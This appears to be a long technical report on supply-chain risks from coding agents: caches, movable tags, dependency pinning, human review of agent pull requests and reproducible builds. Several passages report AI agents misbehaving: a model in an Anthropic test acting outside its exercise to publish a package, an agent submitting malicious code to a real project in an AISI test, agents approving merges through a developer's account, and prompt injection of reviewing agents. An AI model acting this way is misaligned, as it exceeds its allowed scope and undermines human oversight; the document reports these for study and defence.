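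When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. But the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the prompt that said there was no internet access, so part of the difference may come from the model trusting what it had been told rather than from bias.

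The evidence for recklessness is stronger. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. When it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, the model stopped using the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

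Reminders of the task's limits also became less effective as the model continued to work. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction not to publish anything is therefore a weaker safeguard than an environment from which the agent cannot publish. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state clear limits in the prompt and to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

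## Environments, caches and references resolved later

An agent can change what a program does without editing its source or adding anything that starts by itself. Programs depend on the settings, tools and libraries around them, and a build may reuse an old result or download code that did not exist when the reviewer read the diff.

### State around the source

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. They can affect where it looks for other programs, which server it contacts or which features it turns on. A program normally passes its variables to any program it starts, so a value set in the developer's terminal also reaches the builds and tests she runs there.

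Suppose the formatter tidy takes its maximum line length from an environment variable, set to 80 on the developer's machine and 100 on her colleague's. The two can then get different results from running the same version of tidy on the same file. If an agent changes the value in a file that her terminal loads at startup, every terminal she opens afterwards will use the new value. That file is usually in her home directory, so the diff does not show the change. Some projects keep a file of environment variables in the workspace, but developers often set Git to ignore it because it holds passwords.

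Python programs run through an interpreter, a program that reads source code and runs it. The interpreter can load startup files before the program, and these files are often stored with the Python installation rather than in the project. A change to one of them can affect every program that uses that installation, including the tests. The developer can guard against this by running the tests in an installation that the agent has never been able to change, such as a disposable environment.

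A container image is a packaged set of files, including an operating system's libraries and tools, that people use to create environments on different machines. Using the same image removes many accidental differences between those environments. But a project usually refers to an image by name, and the image's publisher can later put different contents under that name.

Development-container settings specify which image a code editor uses for a project. They can also list extensions to install and commands to run when the editor sets up the container. Teams usually track these settings in version control, so reviewers can see changes to them and should read those changes as carefully as changes to a build file.

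Builds also pick up undeclared state by accident. According to *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022), by the software consultancy Tweag, stray files on a machine can affect a compiler's output if nothing limits which files the compiler can read. An agent adds to the problem when it installs a missing library to get a build working, because the source then depends on a library that no tracked file mentions. The build fails noticeably on a machine without the library, but a machine with an older version may produce a different program without any error. People who want others to be able to repeat a build therefore record its environment along with the source.

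### How a build cache works

Compiling a large project can take a long time, and most of its files do not change between builds. A build cache saves time by storing results under labels called keys. For each step of a build, the build tool follows the same procedure:

1. Compute a key for the step.
2. Look up the key in the cache.
3. If the cache has an entry for that key (a hit), return the stored output and skip the step.
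4. If it has none (a miss), run the step and store the output under the key.

Bazel, an open-source build tool from Google, can share a cache among a team. It looks for outputs first on the developer's machine and then in the shared cache. It runs only the steps whose outputs it cannot find, and uploads the new results to the shared cache.

On a cache hit, the compiler does not run. The build tool reuses the output of an earlier build and uses the source that the reviewer has just read, at most, to compute the cache key. Whether this matters depends on how the tool computes that key.

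Suppose the source of tidy is only a word or two long, and there are two compilers, red and blue. On Monday, an agent changes the source to "trim tabs" and builds it with the red compiler. It then changes the source back to "trim" and ends its session. On Wednesday, the developer reads "trim", approves it and builds it with the red compiler. On Friday, she learns that the red compiler has a fault and rebuilds with the blue one. The table shows what she gets with three kinds of key, using the toy hash from the earlier example of hook approvals.

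| Key | Monday: "trim tabs", red | Wednesday: "trim", red | Friday: "trim", blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "tidy" | Miss, so it builds | Hit, returns Monday's program | Hit, returns Monday's program |
| Hash of the source | 3472, miss | 3410, miss | 3410, hit, returns Wednesday's program |
| Hash of the source and the compiler's name | 1809, miss | 4767, miss | 8380, miss |

If the cache key is a chosen name, the developer reviews "trim" but runs "trim tabs". Nobody attacked her, and both the diff and the build look normal. Using a hash of the source as the key fixes Wednesday's build, but on Friday she still gets the faulty compiler's output. Only the last key changes whenever something that affects the output changes.

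A hit on a key of this kind also means that the compiler did not run, but it is much less worrying because an earlier build used the same inputs. Such a hit can also save work after a harmless edit. In an example from VirtusLab's *What Makes a Cache Hit*, a developer changes only a comment in a source file. The compiler runs again and produces identical output, so the next step, which joins the compiled pieces into a program, is a hit.

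GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, lets the author of a workflow choose the cache key. GitHub's *cache action usage* gives an example that combines a name, the operating system and a hash of the project's list of packages. If no entry matches exactly, the workflow can fall back on the newest entry whose key begins the same way. This fallback is reasonable for downloaded packages, because the package manager then fetches whatever is missing, but for finished programs it would bring back the problem in the table's first row.

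### Who can write to the cache

A hash of the inputs identifies what went into a build, but it does not prove that the stored output came from those inputs. If somebody stored a different program under the key 4767, the developer's next build of "trim" would return that program. A cache's safety therefore also depends on who can write to it. Bazel's documentation suggests that teams may want to let only their CI system do so. GitHub warns that its cache contents are "not signed or verified" and that restoring them may change files that a workflow later runs.

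The December 2024 attack on ultralytics initially went through the GitHub Actions cache that the package's build used, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a restriction on such attacks. When an outsider can start a workflow, for example by commenting on a bug report, that workflow can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Like GitHub's limit on fetching code from forks, this restriction does not cover an agent that pushes changes with a developer's permissions. However, a workflow on the main branch cannot restore a cache entry that another branch created, so an agent that works on its own branch cannot use its cache entries to affect a build of the main branch.

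A cache on the developer's machine may have no such separation. Bazel can keep one in an ordinary directory, and its documentation recommends this for sharing results between branches and copies of a project. Giving the agent a private copy of the project will not protect the developer if both copies use the same cache and the agent can write to it. It is safer to give the agent its own cache and to build releases without stored results. If a team suspects a bad entry, it may have to delete the whole cache, since Bazel's shared cache does not record which build an output belongs to.

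### Hermetic builds

A hermetic build can use only its declared inputs. It cannot read a stray file in the developer's home directory or use whichever compiler is installed on her machine. Bazel's guide to hermetic builds recommends treating tools like source code, meaning the build system downloads specific versions of them and manages its own copies.

Hermetic builds make cache keys more reliable, because a key can cover only the inputs that the build tool knows about. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity* describes a cache hit as reusing a guess if anything else can influence the output. In a real case from Bazel's documentation, similar to Friday's build in the table, two developers with different compilers can wrongly share results because Bazel does not track a compiler installed outside the workspace.

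Few projects achieve complete hermeticity. Tweag notes that the build system Nix imposes it by design, while Bazel leaves more of the work to its users. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan recorded 150 million file operations during builds of 70 open-source projects that use Bazel, and identified 2,439 packages that the builds used non-hermetically. Teams can look for undeclared inputs by building inside a container that holds only the source and permitted tools, where a build that needs anything else will usually fail.

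A hermetic build can still have harmful inputs, and it doesn't control what happens after the build. For example, a formatter that reads its line length from an environment variable will still do so when it runs.

### References that change after review

Projects refer to most outside code by name and version, and the code is downloaded only when someone installs or builds the project. The version can be a range, which accepts any release between two limits. By default, npm writes a range when a developer adds a package, and installs the newest release that fits. An unchanged project file can therefore bring in code released after the review.

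Git tags cause a similar problem. A tag is a readable label, such as "v1.0.0", for a particular commit. A project's maintainers, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts, can move a tag to a different commit, yet people often treat tags as permanent.

| Reference | What determines the code | If the publisher changes the code after review |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | The releases available at installation | The new code can run |
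| Movable tag | The commit that the tag points to at the time | The new code runs |
| Exact version number | The registry's copy of that release | It depends on whether the registry allows replacements |
| Hash | The content itself | The tool uses the reviewed code or stops with an error |

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to one version, and a hash is the strictest way to do so. A tag is weaker because it can be moved. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared successive archived copies of public repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 626,008 tag moves, 68% of which changed the project's files. Deletions were far more common but less misleading, because a missing tag usually causes a visible error.

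Only 0.41% of the repositories with tags had moved or deleted any, so an individual tag is unlikely to change. The archive would have missed some changes made between copies, and it cannot show why a maintainer moved a tag. In one clear attack, in March 2025, 346 tags in a copy of a popular GitHub Actions component moved to the same malicious commit. Of these, 340 had stayed in place for at least 148 days, so a tag that has been stable for months can still be moved.

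Rapaport and colleagues also found three packages in the Nix collection whose source no longer matched the recorded hash because a tag had moved. Without a stored copy of the old source, each build stopped with an error. The error is inconvenient, but it gives someone a chance to look at the new code before it runs.

Movable tags are a deliberate part of GitHub Actions. A component's maintainer may keep a major tag such as "v4" pointing at the latest version 4 release, so that users receive fixes without editing their workflows. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its security plans that the code that runs in CI can therefore change. It recommends pinning to a commit hash instead.

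Studies differ on how many people follow this advice. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that only 6.3% pinned any component by hash. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) counted individual references in a much larger collection and found nearly as many hashes as version tags. Part of the difference may come from the unit counted, since a few projects with many pinned components would raise a count of references more than a share of workflows.

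A workflow that pins every component it names may still not be fully pinned, because those components can call others by tag. GitHub lockfiles record an exact commit for every direct and indirect component of a workflow, and became generally available on 28 October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A workflow with a lockfile keeps running the recorded commits when a tag moves, and any update to the lockfile appears in a diff. GitHub points out that somebody still needs to review each component before locking it.

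### Which versions agents choose

Agents now write many of these references. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks across six software ecosystems, including npm, PyPI and GitHub Actions. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any package, and each agent attempted it three times. A run was valid if the agent declared the package the task was designed around, and stale if that declaration did not allow the latest release.

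Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). More than half of these cases came from GitHub Actions, where each agent used a stale, movable major tag in all 30 of its runs. In one example, the agent wrote "v4" when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the figures fall to 12 of 116 runs (10%) for Opus and 24 of 109 (22%) for DeepSeek.

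The difference seems to come from the tools available. GitHub Actions has no built-in command that adds a component at its latest version, so the agents wrote versions from memory, which stops where their training data ends. They had no stale runs in npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that look up the latest release. Some stale choices were deliberate. Both agents chose old versions of the Kotlin programming language for a project that had to work with an old version of Java.

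An old major tag has the drawbacks of both approaches, because the project misses newer major releases and the code behind the tag can still change after review.

YUL, the tool the study is named after, is an agent hook that checks each version against the registry before the agent's edit is written to disk. If the version is stale, YUL blocks the edit and suggests the latest release. With YUL running, Opus corrected 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54. For GitHub Actions, YUL suggested a commit hash, so the corrected references were current and pinned to a specific commit.

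In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs with YUL, DeepSeek suspected that the suggestion was a planted instruction. This was sensible, because the software running DeepSeek had passed on YUL's message without identifying its source. Opus voiced no such suspicion, and its software had given it an instruction to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

YUL measures only whether a version is current. An open-ended version range counts as up to date because it allows the latest release, but it can also bring in code that nobody has reviewed. A low rate of stale versions can therefore coexist with a high rate of references that change after review.

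### Fresh or fixed dependencies

A project that pins a dependency to one version keeps running the code that somebody reviewed, including any security flaws in it. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) warns that developers who pin a version may miss important patches. A project that always takes the latest release gets patches immediately, but it is also immediately exposed to any malicious release.

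*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) used historical npm data to simulate a year of updates with and without pinning. Pinning every project's direct dependencies raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project. The benefit was small. Pinning reduced the average number of references that could still update automatically only from 432 to 428, because most of them belonged to indirect dependencies. In projects with more than about 500 dependencies, pinning increased this number.

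The simulation assumed that nobody ever updated a pinned version, so it probably overstates the downsides of pinning for a team that does update its pins. It also tested only the pinning of direct dependencies. A lock file records exact versions of the indirect ones too, so the results are stronger evidence against partial pinning than against pinning in general. In npm, however, a lock file protects only the project that contains it. If the project is a library, the programs that use it do not inherit its locked versions.

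A waiting period, like pnpm's one-day delay, is a partial solution. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits until a release is three days old before opening a pull request, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. Security fixes are exempt. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 attacks on published software, in which registries removed several of the malicious releases within hours.

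There is still little evidence that waiting works in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) found that early users commonly chose seven days, but it did not test whether the delay prevented any attacks. A delay of three or seven days would not have been long enough to avoid the XZ Utils backdoor, which nobody found until about five weeks after the first compromised release.

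Waiting also conflicts with YUL's rule, which could direct an agent to a release that is only minutes old. Sharma and colleagues object that delays keep projects on outdated versions longer. A modified check could suggest the newest release that has passed the waiting period, or a later one if it fixes a known vulnerability.

For most teams, the best compromise is probably to pin everything by hash and let a tool propose regular updates after a short wait. The code then stays the same between updates, and each version change appears in a pull request. But the reviewer may see only one long string of characters replaced by another, which shows that the code has changed but not how. To find out, she would have to read the dependency's own changes, which may be much longer than the diff in the pull request.

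## What human reviewers check in agents' changes

Many of the defences described so far rely on a person reading a diff. The diff shows new package hashes, approvals for install scripts and edits to CI workflows, but this helps only if the reviewer notices them and works out what they will run. Researchers have used the comments and reviews recorded on pull requests in public GitHub projects to measure how often people examine agents' work.

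### Pull requests that change deployment files

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studies 26,999 merged pull requests to see what happens when an agent changes a program and its deployment files together. Many deployment files cause code to run after the agent has finished, because they tell automated systems how to test, package and install a project.

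The PRs came from two existing collections. AIDev supplied 21,855, all by agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. All date from June and July 2025 and belong to projects that had more than 100 GitHub stars.

Soualhi and Suleiman sorted the changed files by name and location. They first picked out files clearly for deployment, such as CI workflows, container definitions and templates for setting up servers. Next they set aside tests. They then counted scripts in folders such as "scripts" or "tools" as deployment files. Finally, they divided the rest into application code, application settings and maintenance.

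This method categorizes every file without requiring anyone to guess the author's purpose, but it counts some files that can start a program as application settings or maintenance. A JavaScript project file, which can define install scripts, can fall into either category, and a lock file counts as maintenance.

PRs that changed both application code and deployment files made up 4.48% of the agents' PRs in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M. Roughly three-quarters of them changed CI files, and about half of those in AIDev changed only one deployment file. A typical PR of this kind therefore changes one workflow file and several source files.

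These PRs tend to be larger than others, which could affect how people review them. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore tried to pair each one with a PR that changed application code but no deployment files. Both PRs had to come from the same agent, involve the same part of a project and the same family of programming languages, and match on whether they changed tests. From the PRs that met these conditions, they chose the one with the closest number of application files. For example, a PR in which GitHub's agent Copilot changed six Python files and a CI workflow could be paired with another Copilot PR that changed only six Python files. About a third of the PRs had no close enough match, mostly because they were unusually large, so the results describe PRs of ordinary size.

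| Authors and collection | Matched pairs | Formally reviewed: code only | Formally reviewed: code and deployment files | Merged silently: code only | Merged silently: code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

A PR merged silently if nobody except its author commented on or reviewed it. The remaining PRs drew comments but no formal review. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' PRs with deployment files merged silently, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

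Adding deployment files made almost no difference to review of people's PRs. For agents' PRs, it was associated with more review in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M. The MOSAIC-3M result is weaker, because the whole rise in silent merges comes from a gap of 11 PRs out of 80, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. The collections also contain different agents, whose changes maintainers may treat differently. Claude Code wrote nearly half of the MOSAIC-3M PRs that changed both kinds of file, while Copilot and Codex wrote about three-quarters of those in AIDev.

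Project insiders may simply be merging their own agents' work, so Soualhi and Suleiman also looked at 2,232 MOSAIC-3M PRs from contributors with no formal role in the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the PRs written by humans and 63.6% of those written by agents. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, Soualhi and Suleiman found that the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' PRs.

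Human authors' PRs received a review 82.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for agents' PRs. The odds of review were about 4.8 to 1 for humans and 1.7 to 1 for agents, or roughly 63% lower for agents. That figure is easy to misread as a 63% drop in the share of PRs reviewed, which was only about 19 percentage points lower. The comparison covers all of the outsiders' PRs, whether or not they changed deployment files.

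AIDev is missing most of Claude Code's work. GitHub does not supply the list of changed files for very large PRs, so the researchers had to drop 5,004 Claude Code PRs, or 94.5% of that agent's total for the period. MOSAIC-3M is far more complete but much smaller. Both samples include only merged PRs, so they omit every change that a reviewer read and rejected.

### Differences between agents and over time

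The missing PRs matter because Claude Code's changes were unusually large. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 PRs by five agents with 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. The median Claude Code PR changed 495 lines, against 61 to 96 for the other agents. Claude Code's PRs also took the longest to get a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours against one to four for the other agents. Copilot's PRs received the most human reviews, 3.6 on average.

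The review records behind these figures cover 51.2% of Copilot's PRs, but only 5.4% of Codex's and none of those written by people. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people treated most of Codex's changes, and it cannot show whether people review agents' changes less closely than their colleagues'.

Kraishan also found that 6.1% of Codex's merged PRs were undone within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's, even though Codex was the agent with the thinnest review records. However, Codex may have received easier tasks. The count also misses any fault that nobody noticed within 90 days, which could include a hook or build script that quietly runs the wrong program.

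*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code PRs from early 2025 with 567 PRs by the same developers working without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's PRs and 91.0% of the others. They merged similar shares without any revision, 54.9% and 58.5%. A merge without revision may mean that the code was good or that nobody examined it closely.

Watanabe and colleagues also classified a sample of the merged PRs by purpose. Changes to the build appeared in 10.8% of the agent's PRs and 3.6% of the others, and 39.9% of the agent's PRs had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. A reviewer who expects a bug fix is more likely to overlook a change to a build setting in the same PR.

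All of these figures describe agents from 2025, and review habits have changed since. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full PR histories of projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent PRs had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for people's PRs. Soualhi and Suleiman's sample dates from when unreviewed merges were most common, so their 43.1% to 56.2% probably overstates the current rate.

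Even this trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' PRs, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had started the agent, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human PRs. Agents' PRs receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

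Other findings on the trend conflict. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both results could be true if more projects now require a review while each reviewer reads less carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by humans. The extra rounds may reflect more careful review or more faults to fix, and the analysis leaves out PRs that nobody discussed.

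### What a review record can establish

A PR with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. The developer may have watched the agent work, read the diff in her own editor or discussed the change with a colleague before merging it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agents' PRs in popular projects. They classed these PRs as unreviewed because they could not tell from the data whether anyone had read the changes without leaving a record.

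When Duma and colleagues restricted the comparison to projects with PRs from both agents and people, the gap in human participation almost disappeared. People took part in the recorded review of 30.1% of agents' PRs and 30.8% of people's. This seems to contradict Soualhi and Suleiman's finding about outside contributors, but Duma and colleagues included insiders and rejected PRs, and did not adjust for size.

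The two groups of PRs differed more in what people wrote. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' PRs and 1.6% of those on people's PRs. A person can give such an instruction after reading the whole diff or after seeing only that a check failed.

A recorded approval does not prove that a person read the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where he is the technical lead. From 3 to 16 October 2026, GitHub allowed a merge into the company's main branch only after an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges, not counting automatic dependency updates, met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

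The agent sometimes passed on Manji's decision and sometimes made the decision itself because he had left it to the agent, but neither he nor GitHub recorded which. The case comes from a single small company, but Manji could compare GitHub's records with transcripts of the agents' sessions. Researchers studying public projects usually have only the GitHub records, in which these 71 approvals would look like ordinary human reviews.

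Manji also asked the company's two engineers, on a five-point scale, whether they had read and understood every changed line. One answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings before posting anything. That engineer once found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though it had passed in CI.

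Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and added little when they only confirmed what the automated checks had shown. Two engineers are too few to represent the profession, but their answers suggest that an approval can be worthwhile even if the reviewer skipped many lines. The record of an approval can also hide a reservation. One engineer approved two PRs on condition that somebody made a further fix, but GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

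### Which files receive attention

Researchers studied how reviewers divide their attention long before agents wrote many PRs. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and *First Come First Served* (2022) reports that developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the file shown last. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a similar pattern in the development of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial code editor, where files higher in the list received more comments. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that reordering the files led to 23% more comments in an evaluation with 29 expert reviewers.

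Alphabetical order probably favours some of the files that can start a program. GitHub's workflow files and VS Code's task definitions are in folders whose names begin with a dot, which usually sorts before letters. Build files, install settings and a folder called "scripts" usually come later, after much of the ordinary source code.

A newer and much larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), found that a file's position had only a small effect. It analysed 330,343 PRs from 182 projects and checked whether each file soon needed a bug fix. The share of files that did rose from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth place, but the overall correlation with position was close to zero. Later bug fixes are also a crude measure of what reviewers missed, because a fix may concern a different fault.

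The number of files had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file in a PR reduced any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. This reduction compounds, so a file in a 20-file PR has only about a fifth of the odds of a file in a two-file PR. When an agent combines several tasks in one PR, anyone reviewing it is therefore less likely to comment on a line that runs at the next install.

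Comments don't reliably show that reviewers have caught a file's faults, though. Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments. Reviewers may have recognised a difficult file, discussed it and still missed the fault.

Reviewers' attention also depends on the type of file. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that build files receive disproportionately little attention and that reviewers discuss tests less than other code. Only about 1% of review comments concern security. Among deployment files in AIDev, Soualhi and Suleiman's data show that PRs with automation scripts went through an average of 3.1 rounds of outside review, compared with 2.2 for those with CI files. Reviewers may find it easier to discuss a script's logic than a few lines of settings, even though a CI service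 runs those settings automatically.

It is harder to assess how people review generated files, such as lock files and build output, because researchers often set these files aside. Soualhi and Suleiman group lock files with documentation, and Kraishan excludes diffs with more than 5,000 added lines from the code analysis because they are probably generated. These choices make sense for studying how programmers write code, but as a result the studies offer little evidence about how closely people read the files in which an unexpected change would be hardest to spot.

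### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

If people often skim large changes, agents might review them better. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents have already made routine human review unnecessary. Earlier research found that teams use review to find defects, enforce a common style, share knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this faster and at lower cost. A human reviewer reads a diff, but an agent can also read the complete files, the tests, the project's history and its documentation. It can then write and test a fix.

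Monperrus thinks that having agents write code while people review it cannot last. Agents' code usually looks plausible and careful reading is tiring, so people approve changes because the tests pass. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, which lengthens the queue and pressures reviewers to hurry. He would have a separate agent review each change, but a person would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code that somebody must legally take responsibility for.

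The measurements support part of this argument. Reviewers examine larger PRs less closely, and human review is slow. In Soualhi and Suleiman's samples, agents' PRs with deployment files took a median of 15.6 to 49.8 hours to merge when people reviewed them, compared with about half an hour when nobody did. Some of that difference is probably because harder changes get more review. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies on tests of how well agents fix known bugs and write review comments, which do not measure whether agents notice something that will run later.

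A reviewing agent could help with some deferred execution artifacts because it can read beyond the diff. If someone added lines to the tidy script from the earlier example, the agent could search the project, find the approved hook that calls the script and report that the new lines will run after every edit. It could also read all the code behind an updated package hash, which few people have time to do.

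A reviewing agent that receives only the diff lacks the same files as a person who reads only the diff. Giving it the whole project does not fully solve the problem, because it often works from a fresh clone, which leaves out Git hooks, files that Git ignores, settings in the developer's home directory and her build cache. An agent on the developer's machine could inspect these, but building the project or running the tests there would trigger the artifacts it was supposed to check. It would be safer to copy the whole workspace and the relevant settings into a sandbox that holds no passwords or keys.

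Monperrus's main answer to missed defects is to have several agents review a change and require them to agree. Suppose each of three agents misses a fifth of the faults in the files it reads, and their errors are independent. All three would then miss only 0.8% of those faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if none of them receives the hooks directory, all three will miss every harmful hook, and so will a fourth agent given the same files. The 0.8% figure is also too low for the files they do read, because models often share weaknesses. Monperrus accepts that an agent may overlook the kind of flaw that a similar model tends to write, and suggests using specialised models for security reviews.

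He also acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, which could lead a reviewing agent to approve a harmful change. Nakibly and Babo found that attackers already hide instructions for maintainers' agents on GitHub. Hidden text that only agents receive cannot influence a human reviewer, though she may still miss a harmful line.

These weaknesses make it harder to decide which changes are routine. Monperrus includes dependency updates among the changes for which an agent's approval is enough. An agent's help is especially valuable for these updates, but outsiders write the new code and could include instructions for the agent in it. An agent could list what the new version will run and when, and leave the approval to a person.

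In July 2026, a maintainer of a public open-source project stopped malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 by refusing to approve it, according to the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent had submitted the code during an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI cautions that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases during the test, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

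## Reproducible builds as a check on what was built

Reviewers read source code, but people run the program built from it, which is very hard to check directly. If the build is reproducible, other people can repeat it from the reviewed source and see whether they get the same program.

### Equal inputs, equal output

*Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, gives the standard definition. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified outputs.

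The output must depend only on the source code, the build environment and the build instructions, not on who runs the build or when. The environment includes the versions of the compiler and libraries, the build's settings and any environment variables it uses. The software's developers or distributors decide which of these details matter and which files have to match. Those files usually include programs and packages, but not build logs.

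Hermetic builds, described earlier, restrict a build's inputs, while reproducibility concerns its output. A hermetic build can still give different results if a tool makes a random choice. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to correct the tools, noting in *Reproducible Builds* (2021) that most confined build environments cannot fix this kind of problem.

### How to check a package

Suppose a Linux distribution publishes the formatter tidy as a finished package, and an outsider wants to check it. The procedure has five steps:

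1. Fix the inputs by naming an exact version of the source and of everything the build needs.
2. Record the environment of the original build.
3. Rebuild the package on an independent machine, using that record.
4. Compare the hash of the new package with the hash of the published one.
5. If the hashes differ, find out what changed.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, records the build environment in a buildinfo file, which lists the source version, the version of each package installed for the build, and the hashes of the results. A rebuilder uses this file to set up a second environment like the first.

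A hash mismatch shows that two packages differ, but not why. The build may not be reproducible, or somebody may have tampered with a build machine. To help people investigate, the Reproducible Builds project developed diffoscope, which unpacks archives, including nested ones, and converts compiled files into readable text. A developer can then compare the two packages much as she would read a diff.

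The rebuilder should be independent of the original builder, since an attacker who controls both can make their outputs match. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a scheme in which many builders publish their hashes and users trust the hash that at least half of them report. An attacker would have to take over at least half of the builders. In its June 2026 report, Reproducible Builds describes a working demonstration for Debian that consults two independent rebuilders before installing a package. The installation succeeds only if the package and all its dependencies are reproducible.

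A reproducible build gives no protection until someone tries to reproduce it. The Open Source Security Foundation therefore has a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that someone has independently confirmed (OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*).

### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. The table follows Lamb and Zacchiroli's account.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
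|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the build date into a program or its manual | Leave the date out, or use one taken from the source |
| Build path | The compiler records the full location of the folder it worked in | Record only the location within the project |
| File order | The computer lists a folder's files in an order that depends on how its disk stores them | Sort the list |
| Archive details | An archive stores the builder's username and the times of the files | Set fixed values |
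| Randomness | A tool processes items in an arbitrary order | Sort the items, or fix the starting point of the random choices |
| Uninitialised memory | Unused space in a file contains whatever was in the computer's memory | Fill the space with zeros |

Dates are the most common cause of differences between builds, so Reproducible Builds proposed a standard environment variable that gives build tools a date to use instead of the current one. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* explains that the value is usually the time of the source's last change, in seconds since the start of 1970. Debian takes it from a package's latest changelog entry, and a Git project can take it from the latest commit. Resetting the computer's clock would not work as well, because builds take varying amounts of time and a tool that runs near the end could still record a different time.

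*Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that setting this one variable raised the share of reproducible packages from 2.1% to 92.6% for Maven (Java) and from 0% to 97.1% for RubyGems (Ruby). Small corrections to the packaging tools then brought RubyGems to 99.9%. The remaining packages ran their own code during the build, for example to put the current time in a version number, so their authors had to fix them.

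If a tool doesn't support the variable, a developer can remove the differences afterwards. Debian has a program that does this but describes it as a temporary workaround. A developer can also give the tool a false clock. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* warns that this goes wrong when part of the build relies on measuring elapsed time, and that it has caused mismatches in the Tor Browser.

A difference between two builds sometimes reveals a real fault. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a genome viewer containing a secret value that changed with each build. The build generated the value securely, but everyone who installed the finished package received the same secret. The solution was to generate the secret during installation.

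### A worked example

The toy hash from the earlier examples shows how one date can spoil the comparison. Suppose the source of tidy is the word "trim", and the build produces a program made up of that word followed by the day of the build. The developer last changed the source on Wednesday, the distribution builds it on Thursday, and an outsider rebuilds it on Friday.

| Build | Output | Hash |
|---|---|---|
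| Distribution, Thursday | "trim thu" | 6799 |
| Outsider, Friday | "trim fri" | 3643 |
| Either of them, using the date of the source | "trim wed" | 9572 |
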